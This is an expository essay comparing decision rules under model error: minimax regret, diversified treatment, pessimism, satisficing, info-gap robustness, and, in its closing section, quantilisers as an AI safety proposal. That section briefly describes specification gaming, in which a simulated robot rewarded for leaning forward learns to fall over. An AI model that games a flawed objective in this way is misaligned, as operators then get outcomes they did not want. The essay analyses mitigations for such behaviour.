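Some errors in a model do no harm. If demand is skewed but its 90th percentile lies 1.28 above its mean, the shopkeeper's order is still right on average even though her normal model is wrong. Lan and colleagues find that the bias is negligible for every decision problem they consider when the true distribution departs from the model in a direction that a small change in the model's parameters would imitate. The fitted parameters then absorb the error. A statistical test that rejects a model is therefore not enough reason to stop optimising with it.

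All three methods optimise fully, and none is a less aggressive rule in the sense used here. When the shopkeeper's model is badly wrong, she does better to rely on it less, but that doesn't require her to order more cautiously. The better method places the larger order when the true standard deviation is 1.1.

This remedy works only for someone who can calculate what untried decisions would have yielded. The analyst could not, because she had seen payoffs only at 0 and 0.4, and she could not have learned what happens at 2 by fitting her line to those two points differently. A trial at $x=1$ would have shown her whether the line or the curve was right, since the payoff there is 0.6 on the line and zero on the curve.

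## Rules that limit the worst-case regret

The analyst with the straight line could have found the best amount if she had known the probability that the curve was right. If she has no basis for such a probability and cannot run a trial, she can still work out her regret, relative to the truly best amount, in each of the two cases. If she picks an amount $x$, her regret is $(x-0.5)^2$ if the curve is right and $1.2-0.6x$ if the line is right. The worst-case regret is 2.25 for plug-in optimisation and 0.96 for staying within the data. The minimax-regret choice, which makes the worst-case regret as small as possible, is an amount of about 1.2, where her regret is 0.48 in either case. This is three times the largest amount in the data, but well below the plug-in choice of 2.

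### Judging a rule in every possible state

Wald's framework extends this calculation to decisions that depend on data, by judging a rule on its average welfare over repeated samples in every state the decision maker thinks possible. A rule is inadmissible if some other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, and Wald recommended discarding such rules. Many usually remain, because one rule does better in some states and another in others. Manski compares three ways of choosing among them:

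- The Bayesian criterion averages welfare over the states, using a prior, and picks the rule with the highest average.
- Maximin picks the rule with the highest welfare in its worst state.
- Minimax regret picks the rule whose largest regret, over all the states, is smallest.

In the notation of the first section, with $d$ for any available action, minimax regret solves

$$\min_{c(\cdot)}\;\max_{s}\Big(\max_{d}\,w(d,s)-E_s\{w[c(\psi),s]\}\Big).$$

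Manski prefers minimax regret because he finds the Bayesian criterion appealing only when the prior has a credible basis. Maximin is often extremely cautious. For example, if the default is certain to be worth zero and a new treatment might do harm, maximin keeps the default no matter how well the treatment does in a trial.

In this framework, a model is only a means of producing a rule. Manski argues that one should judge the rule in all the states one thinks possible, including those the model cannot represent. Suppose the shopkeeper from the previous section thinks the standard deviation of demand could be anything from 1 to 1.1, while her model assumes it is 1. By this standard, she should still use the model if she has 50 past observations, because its largest average squared error over that range is smaller than that of empirical optimisation, but she should drop it if she has 1,000.

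A rule can perform well even if it relies on an absurd estimate. With two options, as *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* points out, average regret is the probability of choosing the worse option multiplied by the value lost by choosing it. In one of its examples, a patient has a tumour that may be malignant and that surgery always cures. Welfare without surgery is 1 if the tumour is harmless and 0 if it is malignant, and welfare with surgery is 0.5 in both cases. A doctor with no data who always operates, or never does, can have an average regret as high as 0.5. If she instead knows whether one earlier patient's tumour was malignant, and operates only if it was, her estimate of the malignancy rate is an absurd 0% or 100%. Yet her average regret is never more than 0.0625, which it reaches when the true rate is 25% or 75%.

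Plug-in optimisation also does well by this standard when comparing two treatments. Suppose a trial gives an unbiased, normally distributed estimate of the difference between them, with standard error $\sigma$. Plug-in optimisation then means choosing the treatment with the higher average result. Its average regret is largest when the true difference is about $0.75\sigma$. At that point it picks the worse treatment 23% of the time, and its average regret is $0.17\sigma$. No other rule has a lower maximum average regret, according to Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*.

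A very common, more cautious rule replaces the existing treatment only if the improvement is statistically significant. At the 5% level, this means an estimate above $1.645\sigma$. By the same calculation, this rule's maximum regret is $0.84\sigma$, about five times as high, because it often rejects treatments that work. Armstrong and colleagues cite Aleksey Tetenov's calculation that, to justify such a threshold, the decision maker would have to count the loss from a mistaken switch 102 times as heavily as an equal loss from mistakenly keeping the existing treatment.

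### Dividing a treatment

In that comparison, more data would eventually reveal the better treatment. Often, though, the data leave a range of possible effects that a larger sample would not narrow. Suppose a planner can treat any share $\delta$ of the population, but knows only that the treatment changes welfare by between −2 and +6 per person compared with the status quo. If the effect is +6, her regret is $6(1-\delta)$, because the untreated miss out. If the effect is −2, her regret is $2\delta$. The largest regret always occurs at one of these extremes, so she can ignore the effects in between.

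| Share treated | Regret if the effect is −2 | Regret if the effect is +6 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Treating 75% makes the two regrets equal, and any other share would make one of them larger. With a lower bound $L$ below zero and an upper bound $U$ above it, the planner solves $U(1-\delta)=-L\delta$ and gets

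$$\delta=\frac{U}{U-L},\qquad\text{largest regret}=\frac{-LU}{U-L}.$$

Manski published this argument for diversification in 2009. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the general version for two treatments, A and B, whose effects both lie between known bounds. The share that should receive B is

$$\frac{U_B-L_A}{(U_B-L_A)+(U_A-L_B)},$$

which reduces to $U/(U-L)$ when A is a status quo worth exactly zero. Giving everyone the same treatment rules out one kind of mistake completely but leaves the other at full size. Dividing people between treatments allows both kinds of mistake and makes each of them smaller.

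A Bayesian would rarely treat only some of the people. Average welfare changes in proportion to the share treated, so she treats everyone if her expected effect is positive and no one if it is negative. If she thinks all effects from −2 to +6 are equally likely, she expects a benefit of 2 per person from treating everyone and 1.5 from treating 75%. Treating 75% reduces the largest regret from 2 to 1.5, but it also reduces the expected benefit by a quarter. If she will decide again later and picks the untreated quarter at random, they serve as a control group, and what she learns from them may be worth more than the benefit they miss.

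The bounds matter as much here as a prior does in a Bayesian calculation. A planner who raises the upper bound from 6 to 14 because she cannot rule out a spectacular success should treat 87.5% instead of 75%, however unlikely she thinks that success is.

### When the best rule is fractional

The planner above knew the bounds exactly. In practice she has to estimate them, and then sampling noise partly replaces deliberate diversification. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, solve a simple case completely. A trial measures the effect $\mu$ in one population, such as volunteers, with a normal error of standard deviation $\sigma$. The effect in the population that matters may differ from $\mu$ by up to $h$ in either direction. The minimax-regret rule depends on how large $h$ is compared with $\sigma$:

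- If $h\le\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about $1.25\sigma$, the planner should treat everyone when the estimate is above zero and no one when it is below. She should act as though the trial population were the right one.
- If $h$ is larger, she should treat only a fraction for estimates near zero. In Qiu and Stoye's solution, this fraction rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the estimate goes from $-h^*$ to $h^*$. The number $h^*$ is always smaller than $h$. It is close to zero when $h$ is just above the threshold, and close to $h$ when $h$ is much larger.

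If the planner follows the sign of the estimate, her regret can be as high as $(\mu+h)\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\mu=0$ this is $h/2$, and no rule can guarantee less, because the data look the same whether the true effect is $h$ or $-h$. When $h$ exceeds the threshold $\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2}$, the slope of the formula at $\mu=0$ is negative, so her regret can be even higher when $\mu$ is slightly below zero, since the treatment may work while the trial points the other way. Above this threshold, a fractional rule can bring the maximum back down to $h/2$.

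Suppose $h=2\sigma$ and the estimate is $1\sigma$. Then $h^*$ is about $1.88\sigma$ and the planner should treat 77%, close to the 75% she would treat if $-1\sigma$ and $3\sigma$ were known bounds. The fractional rule reduces the largest regret only from $1.05\sigma$ to $1.00\sigma$. At $h=5\sigma$, the reduction is from $3.37\sigma$ to $2.5\sigma$. Diversification therefore gains very little unless the doubt about the model is several times the sampling error.

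Qiu and Stoye apply the rule to a Colombian college subsidy, asking whether the government should raise the ability score that students need to qualify. The data identify the subsidy's effect only for students at the edge of eligibility. The estimated loss from raising the threshold is about $6,350 per affected student, with a standard error of about $1,100. Qiu and Stoye consider three increases in the threshold and three assumptions about how quickly the effect changes away from the edge. The rule keeps the old threshold in five of the nine combinations and raises it with a probability between 6% and 24% in the other four. They admit that they chose the three assumptions ad hoc, and the recommended probability depends heavily on them.

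Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, extends the theory to many observations and more complicated states. Yata applies it to a school-building programme in Burkina Faso and finds that extending the programme to the best-placed fifth of the villages it had left out would not be cost-effective. When the minimax-regret rule is all-or-nothing, it follows the sign of an estimate that has less bias but more variance than the estimate with the smallest worst-case squared error. Accepting bias to reduce variance is therefore less attractive when choosing between two policies than when choosing an amount.

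Above the threshold, infinitely many rules share the smallest maximum regret, according to *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026). One of them is a smooth curve that would treat 79% in the example with $h=2\sigma$. The survey *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a proposal to break the tie by picking the rule that randomises for the smallest set of results. If the planner cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, instead of their average, minimax regret may not narrow the choice at all. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) proves that every rule then has the same maximum regret under common trial designs.

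Fractional rules have a different justification when the planner dislikes large regrets more than in proportion to their size. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, minimise the average of squared regret, which equals the square of average regret plus its variance. If the planner has probability $p$ of being wrong about which treatment is better, and gives a share $\epsilon$ of people the other one, her average squared regret is proportional to

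$$p\,(1-\epsilon)^2+(1-p)\,\epsilon^2 .$$

This is smallest at $\epsilon=p$, so she should treat everyone alike only if she is certain. In their example, a trial has 100 successes and 99 failures, with each success worth +1, each failure −1 and the status quo zero. Under plug-in optimisation she would treat everyone, but if a single success had been a failure she would treat no one. Under their rule she would treat 54%, or 46% after that change.

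This stability lowers average welfare. For a treatment whose true effect equals one standard error, Kitagawa and colleagues report the following.

| | Plug-in optimisation | Rule for squared regret |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 0.159 | 0.209 |
| Standard deviation of regret | 0.365 | 0.270 |
| Average squared regret | 0.159 | 0.113 |

In the paper's main setting, rules that treat everyone or no one according to a cut-off are admissible under ordinary regret, but every such rule is inadmissible under squared regret. The case for dividing people between treatment and no treatment therefore depends entirely on the planner's reason for penalising large regrets so heavily.

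### Why overestimates hurt more than underestimates

Someone who chooses among many options by their estimates is maximising a proxy for their true values. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a bound on the regret that results. As before, let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$, $V_i$ its estimate, $k$ the truly best option and $i^*$ the one with the highest estimate. Then

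$$\mu_k-\mu_{i^*}\;\le\;\min_i\big[(\mu_k-\mu_i)+(\mu_i-V_i)\big]+\max_i\,(V_i-\mu_i).$$

The bound comes from rearranging the identity from the first section and replacing the actual disappointment with the largest possible one. The sum in square brackets equals $\mu_k-V_i$, which is smallest for the option with the highest estimate, so the first term is $\mu_k-V_{i^*}$. Regret equals that term plus the disappointment from the chosen option, $V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}$, which cannot exceed the largest overestimate of any option.

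The first term is small if at least one good option isn't badly underestimated, but the last term is small only if no option is badly overestimated. Suppose one option is worth 10, another 999 are worth nothing, and the estimates are exact except where stated. If the decision maker overestimates a single worthless option by 11, she picks it and loses 10. If she underestimates all 999, she loses nothing. She also loses nothing if she underestimates the best option by 9, because its estimate of 1 is still the highest.

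The bound can overstate the regret. If a worthless option has an estimate of 5 and the best option has an estimate of 10, the error does no harm because the worthless option isn't chosen, but the bound's last term still counts the error in full. Buckman and colleagues prove that some problems reach the bound. They argue that most realistic ones come close, because bad policies usually far outnumber good ones and there is too little data to assess most of them. This is plausible for a search over millions of policies, but much less so for a shortlist of five.

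### Pessimism

Suppose that, with high probability, each estimate is within $u_i$ of the truth. A pessimistic decision maker picks the option with the highest $V_i-\alpha u_i$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 for plug-in optimisation to 1 for full pessimism. This score is too high by at most $(1-\alpha)u_i$ and too low by at most $(1+\alpha)u_i$, so the bound becomes

$$\min_i\big[(\mu_k-\mu_i)+(1+\alpha)\,u_i\big]+(1-\alpha)\max_i u_i .$$

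At $\alpha=1$ the last term disappears, and regret is at most the shortfall of any one option plus twice its uncertainty. A single good, well-measured option is therefore enough for a useful guarantee. If she knows the best option's value to within 1 and the values of a hundred others only to within 10, the bound is 11 under plug-in optimisation and 2 under full pessimism. If every option is equally uncertain, the two rules have the same bound. They also make the same choice, because pessimism then subtracts the same amount from every estimate.

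Buckman and colleagues write that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between 0 and 1, but their bound doesn't support this, because it never rises as $\alpha$ increases. A small increase in $\alpha$ adds one option's uncertainty to the bound and subtracts the largest uncertainty of any option. The reason to stop short of full pessimism is its effect on results other than the worst case.

Pessimism does the most harm when the good options are the poorly measured ones. Suppose one option is worth 15 and its estimate could be wrong by up to 10, while a familiar option is worth 8 and its estimate could be wrong by up to 1. If both estimates happen to be exactly right, a fully pessimistic decision-maker still subtracts the largest possible error from each, compares 5 with 7, and picks the familiar option, which is worth 7 less than the other.

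The company from the first section, whose default is worth zero, gives an idea of how pessimism affects average value. Switching only when the 95% lower bound on a replacement's value is above zero amounts to requiring statistical significance. If replacements average −1, this rule yields 0.02 and plug-in optimisation yields −0.02, so pessimism gains 0.04. If they average +1, the rule yields 0.58 and plug-in optimisation yields 0.98, so pessimism loses 0.40. In either case, the replacements the company adopts would rarely turn out worse than their lower bounds, so it could not detect the loss by checking whether its forecasts were met.

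Buckman and colleagues tested these predictions on programs that had to learn a task from a fixed record of another player's actions. In a small grid world, and in four simplified video games with records of 500,000 steps, plug-in optimisation did well when the recorded actions were random and badly when they were nearly optimal. A nearly optimal player tries few alternatives, so the record doesn't show how most of them would turn out. Pessimism matched the nearly optimal player and improved somewhat on weaker ones, except in the game Freeway. In Freeway, pessimism barely improved on the recorded player, while plug-in optimisation was nearly optimal for records of intermediate quality.

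A related method penalises any departure from past behaviour, even when the record has plenty of data on the alternative. Buckman and colleagues show that this is a crude form of pessimism that assumes the largest possible uncertainty everywhere. Because the penalty doesn't shrink as data arrives, the method may not approach the best policy even with unlimited data. They still used it in the video games because in 2020 they knew of no better measure of uncertainty for neural networks.

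### The effect of options nobody chooses

Critics of minimax regret object that adding an option can change the ranking of the others, even when nobody would choose the new one. Suppose that the planner in the earlier example, where the treatment has an effect of −2 or +6, must treat everyone alike. A third policy then becomes available, worth +5 if the treatment is harmful and −10 if it is helpful.

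| Policy | Value if harmful | Value if helpful | Largest regret, two policies | Largest regret, three policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Treat everyone | −2 | +6 | 2 | 7 |
| Third policy | +5 | −10 | – | 16 |

With only the first two policies available, the minimax-regret choice is to treat everyone. Adding the third changes the choice to treating no one, although the third policy is by far the worst of the three on this criterion. Adding it would not change the ranking of the first two under the Bayesian criterion or maximin. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), if an option is best in at least one state, someone can exploit this problem to make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitably designed alternative.

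A defender of minimax regret can reply that the third policy is relevant, because regret measures the distance from the best available action and the new policy raises the best available result in the harmful state from 0 to 5. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) states a weaker condition that minimax regret does satisfy: adding options that are never strictly the best in any state cannot change the choice among the others. Mediocre proposals therefore cannot alter the planner's choice among the existing options, but a proposal that is the best in one unlikely state still can. She should therefore fix the list of options before calculating anything, and check whether each could really go ahead.

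### The prior behind the rule

A deeper objection comes from Wald's own complete class theorem. As *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states it, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal under some prior or is a limit of such rules. One of the theorem's technical conditions is that the set of states is compact, which for a range of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its end points.

With two states, we can see why by plotting each rule as a point, with its average loss in one state on the horizontal axis and in the other on the vertical axis. Because a decision maker can randomise between rules, the points fill a convex region. An admissible rule must lie on the lower-left edge, since otherwise some other rule would do at least as well in both states and better in one. Through any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line with the whole region on one side. The slope of this line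 gives the odds between the two states at which the rule at that point has the lowest average loss across the two states. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) gives the general form of this argument.

In both earlier examples, the rule implies a prior. The analyst who picks an amount of about 1.2 makes the same choice as a Bayesian who gives the curve a probability of 0.30. The planner who treats 75% acts as if +6 had a probability of one quarter and −2 a probability of three quarters. The expected effect is then zero, so a Bayesian is indifferent between all shares. A critic can therefore ask why anyone should use such a rule without first checking whether the implied prior is believable.

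The theorem guarantees that a prior exists, but it may not be one that anyone holds. In Kitagawa and colleagues' setting, the rule for squared regret corresponds to a prior that gives equal probability to effects of plus and minus 1.23 standard errors. Quadrupling the number of patients in a trial halves the standard error, so it also halves the effects in the prior. Nobody's opinion about a drug should depend on the size of the trial that will test it. The prior is a by-product of protecting against the worst case, and a Bayesian who knows something about the drug would expect to do better with her own.

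When the set of states is not compact, Bayes rules alone generally no longer include every admissible rule, according to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016). Covering the rest requires adding limits of Bayes rules, some of which are inadmissible. For example, the unbiased estimates in Stein's problem are the limit of Bayesian estimates under wider and wider priors, yet shrinkage beats them in every state.

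Maximum regret is also useful to people who disagree about the prior. No Bayesian can expect to do better than someone who knows the true state, so by her own estimate, a rule can't fall short of her preferred policy by more than its maximum regret. Treating 75% falls short by at most 1.5, whatever she believes within the bounds. Armstrong and colleagues trace this defence to the statistician Leonard Savage, who argued in 1954 that a group with different priors might accept such a rule if its largest loss was small, because no member would then regard it as "a serious mistake". The argument requires the group to commit before seeing the data, because afterwards some members will want to back out.

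These rules still optimise a function. Decision theorists have "not wanted to abandon the idea of optimization", as Manski puts it, and have instead looked for other functions to optimise. The new function can be much harder to compute than the old one. According to *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023), finding a minimax-regret rule is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large problem in a reasonable time. Manski considers a simple rule useful if its maximum regret is small enough in practice, even if another rule's is smaller.

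## Rules that stop short of the maximum

A decision maker can also skip the maximisation. The economist Herbert Simon gave the best-known reasons for doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted in 1955 to replace the all-knowing "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power people have. His reasons don't concern errors in the estimates. Savage raised a related problem in 1967. Someone who bets on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with decision theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He suspected that a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would run into paradox, but could not prove it.

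### Satisficing when searching is costly

*We Are Optimizers*, a critical essay on satisficing, uses the philosopher Michael Slote's example of selling a house. Suppose one offer arrives each week, equally likely to be anything from $400,000 to $500,000, and each week of waiting costs the seller $2,000. If her best offer so far is $r$ thousand dollars, waiting one more week will raise it by $(500-r)^2/200$ thousand on average. This equals the cost of waiting at $r=480$, so she should accept the first offer of at least $480,000. On average, she then waits five weeks, sells for $490,000 and nets $480,000. If she decides in advance how many offers to collect and takes the highest, the best number is six, which nets about $473,700 on average.

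This seller satisfices to maximise her net proceeds, which philosophers call instrumental satisficing. A genuine satisficer would take $480,000 even if another buyer were already offering $490,000. *We Are Optimizers* argues that the usual defences of genuine satisficing fail, and that Simon's complaint that optimising demands too much does not apply to an optimiser who accounts for search costs.

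The seller knew the probabilities of the offers, but Manski used minimax regret to work out what to do without such probabilities, according to *When and How to Satisfice*. In a simple case, several options are each worth something between 0 and 10. Choosing blindly can mean getting 10 less than the best option is worth. A full comparison always finds the best option but costs 8. A quick check costs 1 and shows which options are worth at least 5. Taking one that passes, or any option if none does, loses at most 6, including the cost of the check. This is the smallest maximum loss of the three, so the decision maker should satisfice unless a full comparison costs less than 6. The paper's experiment supported some of Manski's predictions about how people satisfice, but not those about when they do.

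### Satisficing with a wrong model

None of this shows that satisficing protects against errors in the model. The seller's standard of $480,000 came from her model of the market. If the real offers range from $380,000 to $470,000, she will turn down every one and keep paying $2,000 a week. If she had collected six offers and taken the highest, she would have netted about $445,000. She could avoid this by lowering her standard after some weeks without a suitable offer, but the result would then depend on how quickly she lowered it.

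A low standard can help, depending on which acceptable option the decision maker takes. The analyst who fitted a straight line of slope 0.6 to a curved payoff might require a payoff of only 0.2. According to her line, any amount from one third to 2 is good enough. If she takes the smallest, the true payoff is 0.22, close to the best possible 0.25, because she has stayed close to the data. If she picks an acceptable amount at random, the true payoff averages −0.43. If she requires 0.9 instead, even the smallest acceptable amount is 1.5, where the true payoff is −0.75. Had the line been right, taking the smallest amount that met the 0.2 standard would have given her 1.0 less than the maximum.

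"Take something good enough" is therefore an incomplete decision rule. In *Satisficing*, Bendor, Kumar and Siegel (2009) complained that Simon's idea still had no standard formalisation, and proposed one that represents people's aspirations explicitly. Any general claim about the regret of satisficing has to specify the standard, the order in which options arrive and how to choose among those that pass.

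### The satisficer's curse

Satisficing doesn't prevent disappointment either. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer’s Curse*, describes a systematic overvaluation that arises whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. Let an option have true value $\mu$ and estimate $\mu+\varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ averages zero, and suppose the decision maker accepts it if the estimate is at least $t$. Her average disappointment is then

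$$E[\varepsilon\mid\varepsilon\ge t-\mu]\;\ge\;0,$$

because leaving out the lowest values of a quantity can only raise its average. The threshold need not be positive for this. If the option is worth zero and the error has a standard deviation of one, average disappointment is 0.29 with a threshold of −1, 0.80 with a threshold of 0, and 1.53 with a threshold of 1.

Marks calls this the most general of the curses, ahead of the winner's and the optimiser's. That makes sense, because the option with the highest estimate has also passed a threshold, the second-highest estimate.

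How much value the threshold rule loses depends on whether the decision maker already has the estimates. Suppose true values and errors are both normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of one. If she examines options one at a time and takes the first with an estimate above 1, she examines 4.2 options on average and gets an average true value of 0.92. Examining exactly five and taking the best yields only 0.82, so the threshold saves effort. But if she already has ten estimates, taking the first above 1 (or the highest, if none is) yields 0.88, while taking the highest yields 1.09. The threshold rule then has a regret of 0.21 against the Bayes-optimal policy, although its average disappointment is lower, at 0.88 instead of 1.09.

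When there is only one option to accept or reject, a threshold can be exactly optimal. If the typical replacement is worth $D$ less than the default, Bayes' rule implies that one should switch when the estimated improvement exceeds $D\sigma^2/\tau^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error and $\tau$ is that of the true values. Rasmusen (1992) concludes that a more successful firm should set a higher threshold for innovations, which maximises its profit even though it makes the firm look conservative.

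### Info-gap robust satisficing

Ben-Haim's rule is more precise about how to choose among acceptable options. The decision maker first sets a required value $r$. She also gives each option an error scale $s_i$, which expresses how unreliable its estimate is relative to the others. For any number $h$, she considers all true values within $hs_i$ of the estimate $V_i$, without saying how likely any of them is. The worst of these is $V_i-hs_i$. The robustness of the option is the largest $h$ at which even the worst value meets the requirement, and solving $V_i-hs_i=r$ gives

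$$\hat h_i=\frac{V_i-r}{s_i},$$

or zero if the estimate is below the requirement. She chooses the option with the highest robustness.

In this example, option A has an estimate of 10 and an error scale of 2, and option B has an estimate of 14 and an error scale of 6. Plug-in optimisation always chooses B. The last two columns of the table are based on the assumption that each true value is normally distributed around its estimate, with a standard deviation equal to the error scale.

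| Required value | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Chance that A meets it | Chance that B meets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.33 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 4 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 84% | 84% |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 69% | 80% |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 16% | 63% |

Robust satisficing favours the reliable option when the requirement is below 8 and the riskier option, B, when it is above 8, so it is not always the cautious choice.

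If she can divide a budget between A and B, whether splitting helps depends on how she thinks the errors combine. With the ranges above, both options can be at their worst together, so splitting never helps. Ben-Haim also considers an elliptical set of errors, in which the options cannot all be at their worst at once. If the errors are independent, robustness is then the average estimate, weighted by budget share, minus the requirement, divided by the square root of the sum over the options of squared budget share times squared error scale. This has the same form as a Sharpe ratio. At a requirement of 4, putting 16% of the budget into B raises robustness from 3.00 to 3.43.

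Robust satisficing is closely related to pessimism, which fixes the size of the error $h$ and picks the option with the highest lower bound $V_i-hs_i$. If the decision-maker sets her requirement equal to that lower bound, the option that attains it has a robustness of $h$ and no other option has more. The two rules then agree, so the regret bound that Buckman and colleagues proved for pessimism also applies to robust satisficing, provided the true errors are no larger than $hs_i$. The regret bound doesn't apply if she chooses her requirement for other reasons.

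Regret can then be large. If the requirement is the value of the default and $s_i$ is the standard error, robustness is the t-statistic researchers use to test for a significant improvement. Suppose one option is estimated to improve on the default by 0.1 with a standard error of 0.02, and another by 4 with a standard error of 1. Their robustness is 5 and 4, so the rule picks the first. If the estimates are right on average, this choice lowers expected value by 3.9 for a tiny increase in the probability of improving on the default. If the requirement were 1 above the default, the rule would pick the second.

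### When robustness tracks the probability of success

Ben-Haim defends the rule by what he calls the proxy property: the option with the highest robustness is also the one most likely to meet the requirement. If true values are normal around the estimates with standard deviations $cs_i$, the probability of success is

$$P(\mu_i\ge r)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{V_i-r}{c\,s_i}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat h_i}{c}\right)$$

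for any option whose estimate is at least $r$. The right-hand side rises with robustness whatever $c$ is, so the decision maker can rank the options without knowing $c$. The same argument works for uniform distributions and for any other family in which all the options have the same distribution once she subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

According to Ben-Haim's 2019 notes, this method requires the mean of each option's true value and a number proportional to its standard deviation, and the options' distributions must have the same shape. He therefore overstates the result in a 2024 lecture, also called *The optimizer's curse*, when he concludes that "We can maximize probability of success without knowing probability distributions!" The notes also give a more general condition, coherence, which is necessary and sufficient for the proxy property. Roughly, the error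 ranges must reflect how likely each option really is to fail. Coherence fails in one of the notes' counterexamples, where the true distribution narrows as the decision variable rises while the assumed error range widens.

Critics object that the analysis starts from the estimate that is in doubt. The formula for the probability of success treats $V_i$ as the mean of the option's true value, which after a noisy study is right only under an extremely wide prior. In the example from the section on Bayesian corrections, option A has an estimate of 10 with an error of 1, and option B has an estimate of 14 with an error of 10. If the requirement is 10, A has a robustness of zero and B has a robustness of 0.4, so robust satisficing chooses B. The formula gives B a 66% chance of success and A a 50% chance. With the prior from that section, the correct posterior probabilities are 24% for B and 42%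 for A.

Ben-Haim objects that Smith and Winkler's remedy uses probability distributions and nobody says where they come from. The objection is fair, but it also applies to his own method. Centring the errors on the estimates amounts to an assumption about the prior, and in this example it makes the less promising option look better.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that chooses among good options at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her article *Quantilizers*, presents the rule as a way to make satisficing precise. Taylor was thinking of AI systems whose stated goal leaves out things their operators care about. For instance, a program told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. Telling it to satisfice may not help, because maximising is a very effective way to meet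 a standard.

A quantiliser starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, which might describe how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated value and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution. To do this, it multiplies the probabilities within that fraction by $1/q$, so that they add up to one, and sets the rest to zero. (If an action straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability inside the fraction counts.) No action is therefore more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution.

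The bound on harm follows in one line. Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be a hidden cost of action $a$, which the estimated value leaves out, and let $P_q(a)$ be the probability that the quantiliser takes that action. Then

$$\sum_a P_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a\gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantiliser's expected hidden cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution when $q=0.1$, and at most a hundred times when $q=0.01$. For example, if a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, one of which has a hidden cost of 1,000 and the rest none, her expected hidden cost is 1. If the disastrous plan has the highest estimated value, plug-in optimisation chooses it and incurs the full 1,000. A quantiliser with $q=0.1$ chooses at random from the 100 plans with the highest estimated values, so it picks the disastrous plan one time in a hundred, for an expected hidden cost of 10.

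No other rule with the same protection has a higher estimated value. If a rule made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, a hidden cost attached to that action alone would break the bound. A rule that meets the bound for every possible hidden cost must therefore keep every action within this limit. It does best by giving each action the most probability the limit allows, starting with the highest estimate and working down until all the probability is assigned.

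This bound limits harm relative to the base distribution, but it doesn't limit regret against the best action. Suppose one of the 1,000 plans is worth 100, the other 999 are worth 1 each, and there are no hidden costs. The quantiliser with $q=0.1$ picks the best plan one time in a hundred and gets 1.99 on average, while plug-in optimisation gets 100. If the best plan were worth a million instead, the quantiliser's regret would grow roughly in proportion, and the bound on hidden cost would still hold.

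In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) combines estimated value and hidden cost into one guarantee. If the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most $C$, the quantiliser's expected true value is at least the average estimate of its actions minus $C/q$. The following table uses $C=0.005$ and estimates spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Fraction q | Average estimate | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
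|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the base distribution) | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.010 | 0.740 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5.000 | −4.0005 |

The best fraction here is $\sqrt{2C}$, or 0.1. If $C$ were 0.5 or more, copying the base distribution would give the best guarantee. This is maximin applied to distributions over actions. The random draw helps because the hidden cost could be attached to any action, including the one a predictable rule would choose.

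The guarantee also requires that actions cannot be much better than their estimates. Carey proves that if hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, one of the two extremes, plug-in optimisation or copying the base distribution, has a better guarantee than anything between them. Large hidden gains among ordinary actions can offset large hidden losses in the base distribution's average, and the quantiliser may keep the actions with hidden losses but drop those with hidden gains. If neither losses nor gains have a limit, only copying offers any guarantee.

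Carey also tried the rule on three computer-control tasks with a deliberately flawed score. In one, a program controlling a one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forward and learned to fall over instead of moving along. Quantilisers trained on human demonstrations beat the program that maximised the flawed score in all three tasks. However, a quantiliser with $q=0.01$ was clearly better than plain imitation of the demonstrations only in the robot task, and quantilisers were somewhat worse in the other two. The abstract's claim that quantilisation outperforms the baselines is therefore too broad. The theory did not predict this pattern, since the only task with a guarantee was a pinball game, where imitation did better.

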